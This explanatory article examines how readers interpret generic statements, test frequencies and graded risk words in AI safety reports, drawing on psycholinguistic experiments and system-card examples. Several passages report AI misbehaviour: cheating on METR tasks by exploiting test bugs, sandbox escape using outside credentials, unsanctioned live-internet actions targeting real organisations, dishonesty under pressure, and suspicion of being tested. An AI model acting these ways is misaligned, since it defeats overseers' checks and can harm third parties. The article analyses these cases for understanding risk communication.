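# How readers turn general safety statements and evaluation numbers into beliefs about AI risk

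## Three forms in which AI risk is reported

Developers, testers and journalists report AI risk in three main forms. A *generic statement* attributes a property to a whole category without giving a quantity, as in "language models flatter their users". A *reported frequency* is a count or rate from a test, with a numerator and a denominator, as in "10 of 122 runs". A *graded word* is a word or phrase that places a risk on a scale without a number, such as "low", "possible" or "cannot rule out". Readers often find all three in one document about one system and must judge from them how dangerous the system is. Psychologists and linguists have studied how people interpret such claims, but much of their work uses sentences about animals, medicines or the environment, so conclusions about readers of AI reports often have to rely on evidence from those fields.

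### Safety evaluations and system cards

A *safety evaluation* tests whether an AI system can do something dangerous, or tends to. Testers give the system a set of tasks and score what it does. One attempt at one task is a *run*. The difference between tasks and runs matters when results are reported as percentages. For example, iAfrica's *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models* reports that the safety company Gray Swan found that OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra exploited loopholes to score well at a rate of "0.8% across 25 scenarios". One scenario in 25 would be 4%, so the figure must come from repeated runs or partial scores, and the article does not give the number of runs.

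Most such results reach the public in a *system card*, the document in which a developer reports a model's capabilities, safety tests and assessed risks at release. OpenAI described its card for GPT-5.6 as a detailed report of its work to understand and reduce the model's safety risks before deployment. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5 explains that the company publishes a card with each new model and, on a separate schedule, a risk report covering all its models together. A card can also change after release. OpenAI amended its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) on three dates within four weeks, once to correct health scores from a misconfigured test.

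The company that develops a model usually also tests it, writes the safety report and sells the model. Anthropic ran most of its evaluations of Opus 5 in-house, and outside testers, including the UK government's AI Security Institute, ran some. Gray Swan set up its tracker because most public data on model safety comes from the developers' own tests.

The readers are a more mixed group. They include engineers choosing a model, researchers comparing several, and officials who may receive a card under a legal reporting requirement. The card for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, two configurations of one model with different safeguards, runs to more than 200 pages. People without time to read it can turn to news articles or to commentators such as the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz. In *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, Mowshowitz (2026) wrote that he had covered so many of these cards that he now concentrates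 on what is new.

### One finding in three wordings

An invented example shows what each form leaves out. A developer tests an AI agent, a system that uses software tools to carry out multi-step tasks. The testers give the agent 200 spreadsheet tasks, each with a necessary file deliberately removed. In 194 runs the agent reports that the file is missing, and in the other 6 it reports that the work is done.

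| Form | How a writer might put it | What the wording leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| Generic statement | "AI agents claim to have finished work they have not done." | How often this happens, and in which agents |
| Reported frequency | "The agent falsely reported success in 6 of 200 runs." | How often it would happen on other tasks, and what harm would follow |
| Graded word | "The risk from false completion reports is low." | The scale: what chance and what harm count as "low" |

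The generic statement has also grown in scope. The developer tested one agent, and the sentence is about all of them.

*Prevalence* is the share of a category's members, or of a system's runs, that show a property. In the invented test it is 3%. A reader who sees only the generic statement has to supply her own figure. Suppose an office manager expects agents to misreport 1% of tasks, which is her *prevalence prior*. She then reads the generic statement, accepts it as true, and now believes that agents misreport 20% of tasks, which is the *implied prevalence*. Her *acceptance threshold* is the lowest prevalence at which she would still call the statement true, say 2%. A writer could then use the statement when the prevalence is 2%, meet her standard of truth, and leave her believing in a prevalence ten times as high.

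With the frequency, she no longer has to make that guess, but she still has to guess how well the figure fits her own tasks. Strictly, 3% applies only to its *reference class*, the cases on which the testers measured it, which here are spreadsheet tasks with a missing file. If 1 ordinary task in 50 lacks a file, and the agent never misreports the rest, it would make false reports in 0.06% of ordinary tasks, or 6 in 10,000. The rate might be higher than 3% on tasks that put the agent under more pressure to deliver. OpenAI built one set of tests for GPT-6 Astra from cases that its existing models handled badly, and cautioned that the error rates are "not representative of average production traffic", meaning ordinary use.

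The manager cannot tell from the graded word what the developer has judged. "Low" could mean that 3% is a small share, that a false report does little damage, or that a colleague would soon notice it. She also does not know whether the next step down is "very low" or "negligible", or what would have led the developer to choose it.

All three forms appear in the opening summary of Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1. Anthropic states that Mythos 5.1 is "less honest under pressure than recent Claude models". This sentence generalises over one model's responses, much as "ducks lay eggs" generalises over ducks, and it gives the direction of the difference but not its size. Anthropic reports attempts to get around safety controls during internal use as a frequency, "fewer than 0.01% of monitored completions" (a completion is one output of the model). It grades the risk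 of catastrophic harm from misaligned behaviour, in which a model acts against its developers' intentions, as "low rather than very low".

### Why a generic is neither "all" nor "most"

The philosopher Sarah-Jane Leslie, in *Generics*, defines generics as general claims about kinds that contain no explicit quantifier. Her examples show why no quantifier, such as "all" or "most", can translate them. "Ducks lay eggs" is true, but it cannot mean that all or even most ducks lay eggs, because male ducks and ducklings lay none. It also cannot mean that a large minority do. If that were enough to make a generic true, "ducks are female" would be true as well, since every duck that lays eggs is female, and people reject that sentence.

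Philosophers usually assume that about one mosquito in a hundred carries the West Nile virus, yet they count "mosquitoes carry the West Nile virus" as plainly true. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Generic Generalizations* gives a parallel case in ticks and Lyme disease, also at about 1%. It also notes that people do not accept "humans are right-handed", although more than 90% of humans are. No single percentage, then, separates the accepted sentences from the rejected ones. Adding "usually" can change a sentence's meaning, since "books are paperbacks" is false but "books are usually paperbacks" is true. The entry also tests such sentences with the question "how many ravens are black?", which one can answer with "all" or "most" but not with "ravens are black".

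One proposed explanation for why people accept "mosquitoes carry the West Nile virus" is that they need fewer instances to accept a generalization when the property is dangerous. Psychologists have tested this idea in experiments. If it holds for AI, it matters a good deal, because statements about AI hazards attribute dangerous properties almost by definition. "Language models deceive users" has the same grammar as both the mosquito sentence and "ravens are black", so a reader cannot tell from the wording whether the writer means nearly every conversation or one in a hundred. Applying this explanation to AI is an inference, since the philosophers' standard examples are animals, people and household objects.

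Lemeire points out in *Why Use Generic Language in Science?* that scientists often report findings as unquantified generalisations, such as "Americans overestimate social class mobility". Careless journalism is therefore not to blame for the form, and a developer who writes that a model is less honest under pressure is following ordinary scientific usage.

### Hazard and risk

A *hazard* is something that can cause harm, regardless of how likely it is to do so. *Risk* combines the chance that a hazard causes harm in given conditions with how bad the harm would be. The invented agent's habit of reporting unfinished work as done is a hazard wherever the agent runs. The risk is small if the spreadsheet lists lunch orders and someone checks it, but large if it sets drug doses and nobody does.

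Graded words are used for both hazard and risk, and readers can easily mistake one use for the other. OpenAI rates the hazard from GPT-6 Astra's cybersecurity capability as "Critical", which means that with the right tools and access the model can find unknown security flaws and develop ways to exploit them across many well-protected systems, without a person guiding each step. OpenAI released the model anyway, arguing that its safeguards reduce the chance of harm. In its card for Opus 5, Anthropic treats the model as able to give significant help to people with basic technical training who want to make known chemical or biological weapons, but judges the catastrophic risk to be "low but still not negligible" because of filters, access controls and other protections.

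*Applications of Risk Science to AI Fairness Evaluation* (Wilson, Kang and colleagues, 2026) cites research finding that English speakers in 1800 strongly associated "risk" with danger, hazard and fear, and that its stronger associations with prevalence and prevention came later. The paper itself uses a definition from risk science, the field that studies how to assess and communicate risks, in which risk is "uncertainty about and severity of the consequences" of an activity for something people value. This definition covers what the assessor does not know, as well as chance and harm. For example, an evaluator who puts the chance of a wrong answer at between 25% and 50% shows uncertainty that a single figure of 40% would hide.

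Researchers often report results without their uncertainty. Wilson and colleagues reviewed fairness evaluations of AI hiring tools and found that results came without any estimate of variability 75% of the time. Only one of 21 common metrics could express uncertainty as a probability. The review covers only hiring, so its findings may not apply to tests for sabotage or weapons. But it directly concerns claims about AI, and Wilson and colleagues stress that employers, job seekers and regulators have reason to use the results in these papers.

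### Several claims, one decision

Suppose a company is deciding whether to let Mythos 5.1 work unattended on its servers. Its security officer knows the claims from Anthropic's summary: less honest under pressure, fewer than 0.01% of monitored completions, low risk. She then finds another figure in Help Net Security's article on the model's successor, *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026). Mythos 5.1 used credentials or files from outside its sandbox, the closed-off environment meant to contain it, in 21% of more than 1,800 test scenarios.

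That is more than two thousand times the rate from internal use, but the two figures do not conflict, because they measure related but different behaviours in very different settings. Anthropic had deliberately weakened the sandbox, and most of the scenarios could be solved only by escaping, whereas the monitored completions came from staff using the model for their work. The officer has to judge which setting her servers resemble more, and she cannot settle that from either document.

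Anthropic's risk grades do not follow any one of the frequencies it reports. In July 2026 the company reported workarounds in fewer than 0.01% of monitored completions of Opus 5 and called the alignment risk "very low". In September it again reported fewer than 0.01% for Mythos 5.1 but called the risk "low", citing greater uncertainty after incidents in cybersecurity evaluations. For Mythos 5.2, in November, the rate in the weakened sandbox fell from 21% to 3.1%, and the grade was still "low". Anthropic added that the new model more often voiced suspicion that it was being tested than other recent Claude models did, which makes its behaviour in real use harder to predict. Each grade has defensible reasons, but a reader who sees only the word cannot work them out.

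Later tests should be able to change whatever belief the officer forms. *Counter-evidence* is an observation that should lower a reader's belief in a claim, and how much it should lower that belief depends partly on the claim's form. Suppose the developer of the invented spreadsheet agent repeats its test with the same agent and the same kind of task, and finds no false reports in 500 further runs. The frequency across all runs drops from 6 in 200 to 6 in 700, or just under 1%. "The risk is low" fits both results. Anyone who judges "AI agents claim to have finished work they have not done" as people judge the sentence about mosquitoes can also still accept it.

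## What people infer from a statement without a number

The office manager in the invented example accepted "AI agents claim to have finished work they have not done" as true at a prevalence of 2%, but inferred a prevalence of 20% from it. Psychologists have been measuring this kind of gap since 2010. They find that people often infer a higher prevalence from a statement than they require to accept it as true, but they disagree about how large the gap is and whether generic statements produce it more than other wordings. Their experiments use invented animals, health headlines and findings from medicine and psychology, not statements about AI hazards.

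### The invented-animal experiment

Cimpian, Brandone and Gelman designed the standard experiment for *Generic Statements Require Little Evidence for Acceptance but Have Powerful Implications* (2010). They asked about made-up species, such as "lorches" and "morseths", so that participants could not rely on their knowledge of real animals. Cella, Marchak and colleagues (2022) describe the experiment's two tasks, which the researchers assigned to participants at random, in *Generic Language for Social and Animal Kinds*. In the implied-prevalence task, participants read a generic statement such as "Lorches have purple feathers" and estimated what percentage of lorches have them. In the truth task, they read that 10, 30, 50, 70 or 90% of lorches have purple feathers, then judged whether "Lorches have purple feathers" was true or false.

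In the implied-prevalence task, participants who had only the generic to go on took it to cover about 95% of lorches on average. In the truth task, the average percentage at which people called the same sentence true was about 70%, and they sometimes called it true at percentages as low as 10%. For sentences with "most", the two averages were nearly equal, at 78% and 76.9%, according to Reuter, Neufeld and Del Pinal in *Asymmetry Effects in Generic and Quantified Generalizations*. Cimpian and his colleagues concluded that the gap between the two tasks was distinctive of generics.

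A gap like this could distort beliefs as people pass a claim along. Reuter and colleagues imagine experts who say "sharks are dangerous" as soon as just enough sharks are dangerous to make the sentence true. Their listeners infer a much higher share, and over many such exchanges public belief drifts away from the facts. In another of their examples, people accept "nuclear plants are dangerous" after a few accidents and later take it to mean that nearly all nuclear plants are dangerous. Something similar could happen with AI, starting from a handful of agents that misreported their work.

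Cella and colleagues repeated the experiment in four studies with 665 participants. They found the gap again, at equivalent levels for invented animals and invented groups of people, and for dangerous and neutral properties. They had reason to expect a smaller gap for people, because members of a social group vary more than members of an animal species. The equivalent gap for people mildly supports applying the result to AI models, which also differ a good deal from one another.

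### The flaw in the averages

The figure of 70% looks like an acceptance threshold, but it isn't one. The researchers averaged all the percentages at which a participant had answered "true". A participant with a fixed threshold would get one of these scores:

| Lowest percentage judged "true" | Percentages averaged | Score |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 10, 30, 50, 70, 90 | 50% |
| 30% | 30, 50, 70, 90 | 60% |
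| 50% | 50, 70, 90 | 70% |
| 70% | 70, 90 | 80% |
| 90% | 90 | 90% |

Reuter and colleagues use the statement "At least one lorch has purple feathers" to show the problem. It is true at all five percentages, so it would score 50%, even though a single lorch with purple feathers is enough to make it true.

The scoring method distorts the result for "most" in the same way. Linguists usually take "most" to mean "more than half". A participant who follows that rule answers "false" at 50% and "true" at 70% and 90%, so she scores 80% even though her threshold is just above 50%. The reported score of 76.9% is close to that, and also to the 78% that people inferred from "most". But the match with the inferred figure may come from the scoring method, so it doesn't show that people require and infer the same percentage for "most".

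For generics, an average of 70% could also come from people who accepted the sentence at 50% and above, and the real gap would then be wider than the reported 25 points. The flaw therefore weakens the contrast between generics and "most", but it does not account for the gap for generics.

Reuter and colleagues replaced the five fixed percentages with a slider from 0% to 100% in steps of one. As before, one group assumed that a sentence was true and estimated the prevalence. The other group now set the minimum percentage needed for the sentence to be true. Each participant saw six sentences about invented animals, one a bare generic and the others with "all", "most", "usually", "typically" and "some". As a check, the researchers dropped anyone who did not answer 100% to the "all" sentence. This left 114 of 150 participants in Study 1, which used plain features such as red feathers, and 104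 of 150 in Study 2, which used dangerous ones such as "deadly red feathers".

In Study 1, people inferred about 10 points more than the minimum for "most", "some", "usually" and "typically". All four gaps were statistically significant, meaning chance alone would rarely produce gaps so large. The gap for generics was in the same direction but was not significant. In Study 2, the gap was significant for all five wordings.

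In Study 1, the bare generic was the only one of these wordings without a reliable gap. Alone, that result would almost reverse the 2010 claim, but Study 1 averaged fewer than 60 people per task, too few to rule out a modest gap, and Study 2 found one. More surprisingly, people in both tasks gave higher percentages for generics than for "most", "usually" or "typically", so they required more lorches with red feathers for "lorches have red feathers" than for "most lorches have red feathers". This is hard to reconcile with people calling a generic true at 10%. People may name a strict minimum when asked for one in the abstract but be more lenient when they judge a particular case, though Reuter and colleagues did not test this explanation.

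The original claim holds in part. People infer a very high prevalence from a generic about an unfamiliar category, and they will often call the generic true at a lower one, but generics are not the only statements that work this way. Some philosophers and psychologists have recommended avoiding generics so as not to feed stereotypes, but Reuter and colleagues point out that statements with "some" and "usually" also have a gap between the prevalence people infer and the prevalence at which they call the statement true. A developer who changes "AI agents claim to have finished work they have not done" to "some AI agents claim to have finished work they have not done" will probably lower the prevalence that readers infer, but readers will still tend to infer more than the minimum that would make the sentence true.

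### Why listeners go above the minimum

One of the two explanations Cimpian and his colleagues considered draws on the philosopher Paul Grice's idea that listeners expect speakers to be as informative as they can. The listener assumes that the speaker means nearly all lorches, because she would have said "some lorches" if she had meant only a portion of them. Reuter and colleagues object that this does not work for "most", because a listener who hears "most" instead of "half" can infer only that the share is above 50%, which "most" already means.

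They prefer the other explanation, in which listeners think of the situations where people normally use a sentence. Suppose someone texts a flatmate to buy "some apples, lemons and cookies", and the flatmate brings home one of each. The flatmate has followed the literal wording but misunderstood the request. In another of their examples, a company advertises that some of its cereal boxes contain a toy, when only 2 in every 100,000 do. The company could defend the sentence in court, but its customers would still have good reason to feel misled.

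On this view, inferring more than the minimum is usually sensible. It leads to false beliefs only when someone uses the sentence in unusual conditions, such as when a writer has a reason to stretch it. People may also avoid using a sentence that they accept as true. Two attacks by Labradors would make "some Labradors attacked children" strictly true, but a careful speaker might say "very few" because she knows listeners would infer more attacks from "some". So how badly a statement misleads readers depends on what writers choose to say, as well as on what readers accept.

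Psychologists ran three experiments on headlines of the form "Experts think...", with 4,891 participants. In the first, 968 people read a headline that began with "Experts" or "Some experts", followed by "think", "believe" or "say", and chose the best paraphrase. With "some", 94% chose "some but not all experts". Without it, 61% did, and the other 39% chose a paraphrase that allowed for all experts agreeing. People also estimated the lowest and highest share of experts that the phrase could refer to. The median estimates were 10% and 90% without "some", and 2% and 50% with it. About a third of those who saw the headline without "some" gave 100% as the highest possible share, compared with 2.5% of those who saw it with "some".

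In the other two experiments, people chose the headline themselves. They read a local news story about a whale that had washed up dead on a British beach. The story gave the share of experts who blamed a collision with a ship, and people chose between the generic headline "Experts believe..." and "Some experts believe...". In the first of these experiments, with 2,068 people and shares from 5% to 100%, the generic headline became the majority choice when the share of experts reached 70%. In the second, with 1,855 people and shares from 60% to 85%, there was a statistically clear preference for the generic headline when the share was 80%, with 69% of people choosing it.

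So people who know the figure and have nothing to gain tend to use "experts believe" only for broad agreement, and readers who infer broad agreement from it will often be right. The exact tipping point is less reliable, because participants could not choose "most experts", which many might have preferred at 65%. Headline writers, by contrast, want readers to click and may not know how many experts agree. "Experts think AI agents will escape human control" would be literally true if a handful of experts thought so, but many readers would take it to describe most of the field.

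### Do dangerous properties lower the bar?

Leslie argues that people accept "mosquitoes carry the West Nile virus" because avoiding all mosquitoes when only a few carry the virus does little harm, while ignoring them because most are harmless may lead to serious illness. It would then make sense for people to generalise readily from a few cases when the property is dangerous. Researchers call this the *striking-property hypothesis*.

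Cimpian and his colleagues tested the idea in 2010 with invented animals whose fur "sheds particles that make it impossible to breathe". Participants were more likely to accept generics about dangerous features than about neutral ones, mainly when few members of the species had the feature. But people may accept the mosquito sentence because mosquitoes carry the virus more often than other animals do, regardless of whether the virus is dangerous. Distinguishing these explanations requires varying danger, prevalence and the comparison group separately.

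In *The role of impact on the meaning of generic sentences*, Mirabile, van Rooij and Schulz (2024) tested how danger affects people's acceptance of generic sentences. They ran three preregistered experiments, whose plans they published before collecting data. In the first, 329 people looked at pairs of grids showing 25 animals each, one grid from each of two Galápagos islands. In each grid, 3, 5, 20 or 23 of the animals had a certain feature. The feature was harmless in half of the trials, such as dark blue wings on a bat, and dangerous in the others, such as high aggression. Participants then rated whether someone could properly say a sentence like "Genovesa bats have dark blue wings". Across the experiments, danger made people more willing to accept a generic, but Mirabile and colleagues concluded that earlier work may have overestimated the effect. They also found that people accepted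 at least some standard examples from the linguistic literature less than linguists had assumed.

Reuter and colleagues found no sign that danger lowers the minimum people set. The minimum was not markedly lower for "deadly red feathers" in Study 2 than for red feathers in Study 1. However, this compares two separate groups of people, so it could easily miss a small effect.

The most careful test is *When Do Generics Feel Justifiable?* (Hermans, Schaeken and colleagues, 2026), a registered report, which means reviewers approved the method before the researchers collected the data. Dutch-speaking psychology students saw tables of data on two groups of 180 aliens, showing, for example, how many Toabos and how many Ackeps sleep under trees. They then rated the sentence "Toabos sleep under trees" from "very unjustifiable" (−3) to "very justifiable" (3). About 25%, 50% or 75% of the group named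 in the sentence had the feature, and the rate in the other group was about 20 percentage points lower, the same, or about 20 points higher. Half of the features were dangerous.

Prevalence in the target group had by far the largest effect on ratings. The 175 students in the analysis gave an average rating of 1.40 when about 75% of the group had the feature, −0.16 at about 50% and −1.31 at about 25%. Prevalence alone accounted for 66% of the variation in ratings. The comparison group had a small effect. The average rating was 0.11 when the feature was more common in the target group than in the comparison group, and −0.15 when it was less common. Danger had no significant effect overall. It raised ratings only at about 50% prevalence, and only slightly, from −0.23 to −0.09.

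Hermans and colleagues suggest that people rely on the number when it is clearly high or clearly low, and turn to other considerations when it is not. They also admit that their design may have weakened the effect of danger at low prevalence, because every student saw every prevalence level and could compare them. The study had a 71% chance of detecting an overall effect as small as the one observed. The researchers had excluded 64 students who rejected an easy logical inference in a practice question, though some of them may have thought the question was a trick. When those students were included, the overall effect of danger became statistically significant, but it still came entirely from the 50% prevalence level.

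These studies suggest that danger makes people slightly more willing to accept a generic, but not by enough to explain why they would accept "mosquitoes carry the West Nile virus" when only 1% of mosquitoes carry it. The experiments also didn't test prevalences that low. The lowest was 10% for Cimpian and his colleagues, 12% in the first experiment by Mirabile and colleagues, and about 25% for Hermans and colleagues. Many AI hazards, such as the attempts to get around safety controls that Anthropic reported for Mythos 5.1, are far rarer than any of these, so the results don't show whether people would accept generics about them.

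The kind of thing a statement describes may also matter. Cella and colleagues report that, in an experiment by Tasimi and colleagues (2017), whether a property was threatening affected whether people accepted general statements about animals and artefacts, but not about groups of people. An AI system is an artefact, but people often talk about chatbots as if they were people, so it isn't clear which result should apply.

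Danger may also change what people infer from a statement they have accepted. One theory predicts that frightening properties seem more widespread than they are. A Bayesian model of generics instead predicts lower estimates, because people expect dangerous properties to be rare. The evidence so far favours lower estimates. Mirabile and colleagues note that Cella and colleagues' participants inferred a lower prevalence from generics about striking features than from neutral ones. Cella and colleagues describe research from 2013 in which people understood "ticks carry Lyme disease" as a statement about what ticks are disposed to do, given their biology, rather than about how many carry it. Someone who reads "language models deceive users" in the same way learns that a hazard exists, but would not take the sentence as evidence that deception is common.

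### Headlines on familiar subjects

Participants know nothing about lorches, so they have little reason to doubt that nearly all of them have purple feathers, whereas readers of health news know that treatments fail some patients. Clelland and Haigh (2025), in *Generic Language in the Communication of Health Research*, took 18 real headlines, such as "Stroke patients recover arm use with virtual reality", and wrote two more versions of each, one in the past tense ("recovered") and one with "some" ("some stroke patients"). The 101 participants saw each headline in one version and estimated, among other things, what percentage of the people described would benefit.

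| Version | Average estimate of those who would benefit |
|---|---|
| Generic | 54.2% |
| Past tense | 55.0% |
| With "some" | 50.0% |

The generic statement produced estimates about 40 percentage points lower than the 95% for invented animals. The topic and the exact question may explain part of the difference, but it fits the idea that people combine the wording with what they already expect. The 95% figure is therefore a poor guide to how readers understand statements on subjects they know something about. AI is only partly familiar to readers. Daily chatbot users have seen many wrong answers, but few people have any experience of an agent trying to escape from a sandbox. If the same pattern holds for AI, readers will probably overgeneralise most about unfamiliar hazards.

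Adding "some" lowered the estimate by only four points. It also made the findings seem slightly less important and led people to guess that the researchers had studied a smaller sample. Changing "helps" to "helped" did not significantly affect any of the ratings. Clelland and Haigh conclude that writers have to state the limits of a finding explicitly, because readers do not infer them from the tense. They tested 18 headlines, all reporting benefits, and suggest that the effects could be stronger for headlines about harm.

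When developers report tests, "the model deceived its testers" is more careful than "the model deceives its testers", because it describes what happened on one occasion. If people read AI news as they read health news, they may not notice the difference.

### Lay readers, specialists and chatbots

A writer may also misjudge how readers will understand a generic because she understands it differently. *Generics in science communication* (Peters, Bertazzoli et al., 2026) compared lay readers, experts and two chatbots. It used 18 conclusions from psychology and medical journals, such as "statins reduce the risk of major adverse cardiovascular events", each in a generic version, a past-tense version and a hedged version with "might" or "the study suggests". The 432 human participants used five-point scales to rate how widely each conclusion applied, from "only to the people studied" to "all people",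 and how credible it was. They also rated how likely they were to read more about it, share it or use it. The researchers collected 50 more sets of responses from ChatGPT-5 and 50 from DeepSeek-V3.1.

Across all groups, participants judged the past-tense conclusions 0.36 points narrower than the generics and the hedged ones 0.30 points narrower. Peters and colleagues had also expected generics to seem more credible, but participants rated the past-tense versions 0.05 points more credible on a five-point scale, a difference of little practical importance. They rated the hedged versions 0.14 points less credible than the generics. The past-tense result offers some reassurance to a developer who worries that a precise report of its tests will sound weaker than a sweeping statement.

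Ratings differed more between groups than between wordings. The 192 lay participants, none of whom had more than a bachelor's degree, read the generics 0.32 points more broadly than the psychologists did and 0.48 points more broadly than the biomedical researchers did. They also rated the generics 0.2 to 0.25 points more credible than either group of specialists did.

Peters and colleagues think the more likely of two explanations for the specialists' caution is that specialists are alert to overgeneralisation in their own fields. The other is that specialists assume everyone in their field knows the usual limits of a study, and so read a generic as already qualified. If so, adding the qualifications should change their ratings very little, but the psychologists' ratings fell 0.49 points further than the lay readers' when the wording changed from generic to past tense. Lay readers rated past-tense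 conclusions only somewhat narrower than generics, broadly in line with Clelland and Haigh's findings on health headlines.

Other scientists and scholars did not differ significantly from lay readers, and Peters and colleagues take this as a sign that knowledge of the particular field matters more than an advanced degree. The evidence for that is thin, because they had only 20 other scientists and could have missed a real difference with a group that small. Those scientists' ratings were 0.23 points below those of lay readers. The ratings also may not reflect what people believed. A participant might give a generic a high score because it is worded broadly, without accepting that the finding applies to everyone.

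If the difference between specialists and lay readers also holds for AI, safety researchers will tend to underestimate how broadly customers read their reports. A researcher who reads that Mythos 5.1 is "less honest under pressure" may think of the particular tests behind the claim, while a customer is more likely to expect the same behaviour in her own work.

The chatbots rated the generics as broader than any human group did. ChatGPT-5's ratings were 0.25 points higher than lay readers', and DeepSeek-V3.1's were 0.53 points higher, although Peters and colleagues had predicted that lay readers would give the highest ratings. The differences in credibility ratings were larger, at 1.05 points for ChatGPT-5 and 0.69 for DeepSeek-V3.1. Some of these high ratings may have been reasonable, since DeepSeek often cited related research to support a conclusion. But 50 chats with one model are repeated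 samples from one system, unlike answers from 50 people, and newer models may respond differently.

Survey participants chose the best wording for a treatment that had produced a medium-sized, statistically significant effect. Among those who made a choice, 64% preferred "this study suggests that XYZ is an effective treatment". Only 6% chose the generic "XYZ is an effective treatment", and many criticised it as overconfident. ChatGPT-5 chose the generic in 52% of its responses, often on the grounds that it was clear and easy for non-experts to use. DeepSeek-V3.1 was closer to the human participants, choosing "this study suggests" in 56% of its responses. ChatGPT-5's preference could affect what people learn about research when they ask a chatbot to summarise it.

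## What an evaluation frequency says and what readers take from it

To interpret a reported frequency, readers need to know what the testers counted, out of how many cases, under what conditions, by what scoring rule, and how much the result might have varied by chance. A test that the UK's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) disclosed in August 2026 is a worked example.

UK AISI's *Incident Report* describes tests of whether AI agents could solve cybersecurity challenges in *cyber ranges*, which are simulated computer networks. Seven models made 122 runs on two ranges. In 10 of those runs, an agent took actions on the live internet that went beyond the test and targeted real people or organisations. The institute counted 19 such actions and has found no resulting real-world harm.

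| Part of the frequency | In the 122-run test |
|---|---|
| Event | A run with at least one unsanctioned action (10), or a single unsanctioned action (19) |
| Denominator | 122 runs by seven models on two ranges |
| Conditions | Open internet access, the developers' cyber filters off, some prompts misconfigured |
| Scoring | Automated scans of the transcripts, then manual analysis by experts |
| Sampling error | A rate of about 4.5% to 14.4%, if the runs were independent |

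### Nineteen actions or ten runs

The two counts describe the same events but can lead readers to different beliefs. Axios' *Safety testers find more examples of OpenAI, Anthropic models hacking during testing* (2026) mentions the 19 actions with no denominator beside the number, and 19 actions could come from 20 runs or from 20,000. The blogger Willison (2026) quotes a passage from the institute's technical report that gives the 19 actions alongside the 122 runs. A reader who divides 19 by 122 gets 15.6%, almost twice the true share of runs with such actions, 8.2%.

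Most of the 19 actions came from one sustained line of activity by one agent, not from separate incidents, so the total depends on how the reviewers divided that activity into actions. Counting runs avoids this problem, but a run with one minor action then counts the same as a run with several serious ones.

The institute also reported how many runs and actions belonged to each of the two models involved. Both of GPT-5.6 Sol's actions occurred in a single run, so simple subtraction gives the rest:

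| Model | Runs | Runs with an unsanctioned action | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 | 43 | 9 | 20.9% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 35 | 1 | 2.9% |
| Five other models together | 44 | 0 | 0% |

The overall figure of 8.2% depends on how many runs each model had, so it doesn't describe any one of them. If the institute had used Mythos 5 for all 122 runs and the model's rate had stayed the same, about 26 runs would have included an unsanctioned action. Someone deciding whether to use GPT-5.6 Sol needs the figure for that model, which is based on a single run.

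### What chance could have changed

A repeat of the test would probably not give exactly 10 runs out of 122 again. A *Wilson interval* is a standard way to show which underlying rates are reasonably compatible with a result. For an observed share p in n runs, the two ends of the interval are

(p + z²/2n ± z√(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)) ÷ (1 + z²/n)

where z is 1.96 for a 95% interval. With p = 10/122 and n = 122, the interval runs from about 4.5% to 14.4%. If testers repeated such a test many times and calculated an interval each time, about 95% of the intervals would contain the underlying rate for those conditions. The interval for Mythos 5 alone is about 11% to 35%, and for GPT-5.6 Sol it is about 0.5% to 14.5%.

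The formula assumes that the runs are independent, meaning that no run affects another, but these runs were not. One agent left accounts and other material online, with instructions for reusing them, and later agents found and used them. OpenAI (2026) adds that GPT-5.6 Sol used something that another company's agent had left publicly accessible. GPT-5.6 Sol's one recorded run might therefore have gone differently if the models had run separately.

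Runs that influence each other usually give less information than the same number of independent runs. If the 122 runs gave only as much information as 61 independent ones, the interval would widen to about 3.6% to 17.8%. The 61 is only an illustration, because the institute's summary doesn't show how strongly the runs influenced each other.

A result of zero also has sampling error. Suppose that none of 122 independent runs had included an unsanctioned action. If the underlying rate is r, the chance of that result is (1 − r)¹²², which falls to 5% when r is about 2.4%. The *rule of three*, a shortcut that divides 3 by the number of runs, gives almost the same answer, 2.5%. A result of zero would therefore be good evidence against a rate of 5%, but it would not rule out a rate of 2%, or 200 events in every 10,000 similar runs.

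By the same rule, the other five models' record of no misbehavior in 44 runs is compatible with a rate of almost 7%, which is higher than the 2.9% observed for GPT-5.6 Sol. Those models averaged about nine runs each. A model that misbehaved in a quarter of its runs would still have about a 1 in 13 chance of getting through nine without misbehaving, so the test cannot show that any of the five is safe.

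More runs would narrow the interval, but they would not make up for testing too few situations. In separate tests, UK AISI found that neither Mythos Preview nor Opus 4.7 spontaneously tried to sabotage safety research. It warned that this did not show that models never would, because it had tested only a limited number of scenarios and the models might have behaved differently if they realised they were being tested.

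### When scoring matters more than sampling

The interval also assumes that the testers classified each run correctly. UK AISI intended the agents to attack only the simulated networks. According to OpenAI, the prompt named those networks and listed several systems as out of scope, but did not specify which uses of the internet were allowed. A scorer who counted only runs that breached an explicit instruction might have found fewer than 10.

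METR, a nonprofit research group that evaluates AI models, had a much larger scoring problem in June 2026, when it was estimating the *50% time horizon* of GPT-5.6 Sol. eWeek's *METR Test Finds OpenAI GPT-5.6 Sol's Long-Task Score Hinges on Scoring Rules* (2026) explains this measure as the time a person would need for tasks that the model completes in half of its attempts. It does not measure how long the model can keep working. METR derives the time horizon from how often a model succeeds at tasks of different lengths, so although it is not itself a frequency, it depends on what counts as a success.

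METR found that GPT-5.6 Sol cheated more often than any other public model it had tested with the same standard software setup. It defines cheating as exploiting bugs in the test environment or using strategies that the task disallows. METR (2026) gives three estimates, one for each way of treating these attempts:

| Treatment of cheating attempts | Estimated time horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
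| Count them as failures (METR's standard rule) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Leave them out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count them as successes | Over 270 hours | – |

Counting the attempts as successes instead of failures makes the estimate at least 24 times as long. The interval around the standard estimate is 5 to 40 hours, and both of the other estimates fall outside it. A reader who took that interval as the full uncertainty would have badly underestimated it.

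Leaving the attempts out removed all the data for several of the long tasks that are most informative about a capable model, so it was not a neutral compromise. The upper end of that interval, 11,400 hours, is more than five years of full-time work. METR does not regard any of the three estimates as a robust measurement. It concluded from other test scores and the long-term trend that the model was not far ahead of its competitors.

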